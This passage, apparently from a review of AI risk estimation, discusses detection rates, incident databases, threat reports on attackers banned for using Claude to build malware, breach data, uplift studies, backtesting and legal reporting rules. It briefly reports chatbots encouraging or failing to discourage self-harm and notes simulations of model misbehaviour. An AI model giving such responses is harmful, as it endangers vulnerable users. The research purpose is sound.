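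The detection rate is therefore another unmeasured factor that needs its own entry in the register. A developer could estimate part of it by asking red-teamers to misuse the model and counting how often its monitoring detects the misuse. The estimate would not cover misuse outside the developer's own systems, for example with a copied model.

### What should trigger a review

According to Jackson and colleagues, participants at the workshop generally agreed that assessors should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new evaluation results and the failure of a core assumption. A fixed schedule could be too slow when AI is changing quickly and could waste effort when it isn't.

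Developers can also review their risk estimate when the number of incidents reaches a threshold, but this works poorly if few incidents are detected. Suppose a developer estimates 12 incidents a year and reviews that estimate whenever it learns of three or more in a quarter. If people detect one incident in five and the estimate is right, this will cause a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. But if there are really 36 incidents a year, the developer will learn of three or more in only 27% of quarters, so in any given quarter it will usually miss that the risk is three times its estimate. If every incident were detected, it could set the threshold at seven. False alarms would then occur in about 3% of quarters, and the developer would notice the tripled risk in 79% of quarters.

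The developer knows when it has given the model a new tool, even if it hasn't detected any incidents. A change like this can also trigger a review before it reaches users.

### What incident databases count

Two of the best-known public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and a monitor run by the OECD, which held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news reports. An incident appears in them only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and if the database then picks up the report and the incident fits its definition. If 70% of the incidents reaching each of these six steps passed it, only about 12% of all incidents would appear in the database.

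The filters are likely to let through dramatic harm to an English-speaking individual, but probably not harm from a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages people in certain postcodes. The databases can also count the same event more than once. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage may appear as a new incident.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for the United States in 2025 in the OECD monitor. Removing duplicates and general articles left three cases, in which four people were harmed. From usage data, they estimated that chatbots gave such responses in about 4 million American conversations that year. Most of the gap is because the monitor mainly records physical harm and lawsuits, while the estimate counts bad answers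 whether or not anyone was hurt. The estimate is probably too high, because they applied failure rates that OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations to all conversations about self-harm.

The same estimates show why assessors need to separate the number of conversations from the failure rate. Bad answers rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the number of conversations in which they could occur rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. An assessor who saw only the rise in bad answers might increase the failure rate in a risk calculation instead of the number of conversations.

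This approach works less well for crime, where attackers and failed attacks are hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public data couldn't show whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more or less harmful.

### Threat reports and breach data

AI developers have better information about attackers who use their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to spread through a network after breaking in. These figures are useful evidence about which steps of an attack AI helps with, but they don't give the number of attackers, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

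Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the banned accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They think attackers are turning to riskier activities, but accept that better detection may have contributed. In principle, detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose there were 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers in each half, and Anthropic always caught half of the low-risk ones. If it caught 25% of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 64% in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. That would be a very large improvement in detection, so some of the rise probably does reflect a change in the attackers, but we can't tell how much from the shares alone.

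The report also can't include attackers who avoided detection or used another company's model. If Anthropic's safeguards drove criminals to open models, the report's figures could improve while the total number of attacks stayed the same.

Security firms see attacks regardless of which AI model, if any, the attackers used, but their data have other gaps. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the company's latest annual report on data breaches uses data from 2025, before the newest AI models. Mengesha and colleagues found that recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the report's last two editions, although breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data.

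Assessors also can't use these records to check how often an attack succeeds. About 96% of the incidents recorded at large financial firms in the latest edition were confirmed breaches, probably because firms deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators mainly after a breach.

### How much of an attack to attribute to AI

Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show how much harm AI had added. In Verizon's report, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. Criminals did this long before they had AI, and the figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. But the title of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, presents the 31% as AI-assisted.

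Jackson and colleagues note that public records of software vulnerabilities typically don't mention AI's contribution, even when other sources have confirmed it. Victims may not know that AI was involved either. Mengesha and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 that include about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud. Only about 4,400 of these (6%) mentioned AI, but about 85% concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true share of frauds involving AI could lie almost anywhere between 6% and 85%.

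Knowing that a criminal used AI isn't enough to estimate marginal risk, since the fraud might have succeeded without it. Assessors also need a baseline of crime committed without AI, but records of such crime are becoming scarce as AI use spreads. If losses in the fraud example reach the predicted $54 million, nobody will be able to observe whether they would have been $20 million without AI. A comparison with the previous year's losses would also include the effects of better defences and other developers' models.

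Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with data from security firms. AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to link a change in attacks to a particular level of capability. They recommend recording the best open and closed models available at each point, because attackers can use the two in different ways. These records would help to date a change, but they wouldn't separate the effect of one release from everything else that happened at the time.

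### Testing part of a risk model

An uplift study avoids much of this problem because it has its own comparison group. Murray and colleagues hope to publish their risk model's predictions before such studies on cyberattacks begin, so that nobody can adjust the model afterward to fit the results. They expect comparing those predictions with the results to be the least noisy test available.

The study has to be large enough to show whether the prediction is wrong. Suppose a risk model predicts that AI will raise the success rate of one attack step from 50% to 65%, and the study finds 50% without AI and 52% with it. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 16, so the predicted 15-point rise could still be right. With 400 in each group, the interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 9, which is clear evidence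 against the prediction. Even if the results matched the prediction, they would support only the model's estimate for that step, not its estimates of how many criminals attack or how much damage they do.

For those factors, assessors can look for effects large enough to stand out in ordinary crime data. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues think security firms should be able to see the increase. More generally, they would treat flat losses as significant evidence against a model that had predicted a tenfold rise. But their models assume that defenders don't respond, so flat losses could also mean that AI helped attackers as predicted while companies improved their defences.

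In backtesting, the assessor builds a risk model from information available at an earlier date and compares its predictions with what happened next. KUExplorer's *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike* (2025) describes a test of this kind at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. Researchers set a forecasting system back five years and used it to predict the next three years of cyberattack trends. According to the university, the predicted volumes of different attack types were within 10% of the real figures. The test covered general trends and did not measure how much AI contributes to attacks.

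Backtesting an AI risk model would be harder because, as Jackson and colleagues note, sources often disagree widely about the damage past incidents caused. The assessors would also have to disregard what they know about the outcome. The same problem arises with experts simulated by a language model, because its training data may include accounts of the attacks it is supposed to predict.

As of October 2026, there was no known published backtest or preregistered test of an AI risk model. The closest work tested something narrower. OpenAI's deployment simulations predicted how often a model would misbehave, but not the resulting harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to insure companies against losses from AI agents. Its categories of loss covered most of the public cyber incidents it compared them with, but the paper states that this isn't evidence that its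 method can predict such incidents.

Without such tests, assessors can at least check whether a model is stable. Jackson and colleagues suggest seeing whether its most important factors stay the same when different panels of experts supply the estimates. If the ranking of factors changes with every panel, decision-makers shouldn't rely on it. A stable ranking is more reassuring, but all the panels could be making the same mistake.

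### What developers have to monitor and report

Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the legal requirements as of May 2026. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. Neither article requires the authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms.

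The EU also asks for monitoring after release, under Article 72 of the AI Act for high-risk systems and Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers have to collect and analyse relevant data, but neither text specifies how to analyse it. A developer could therefore count incidents without estimating how many it had missed.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. They require reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but don't require the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

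Invoice fraud would mostly fall outside the state rules, so the assessors in that example would need other evidence for their register, such as closed accounts, bank records and surveys of companies. Surveys are particularly useful for common harms that victims rarely report.

Stricter reporting rules can make a large difference. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated from industry figures that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about nine per million miles to about five.
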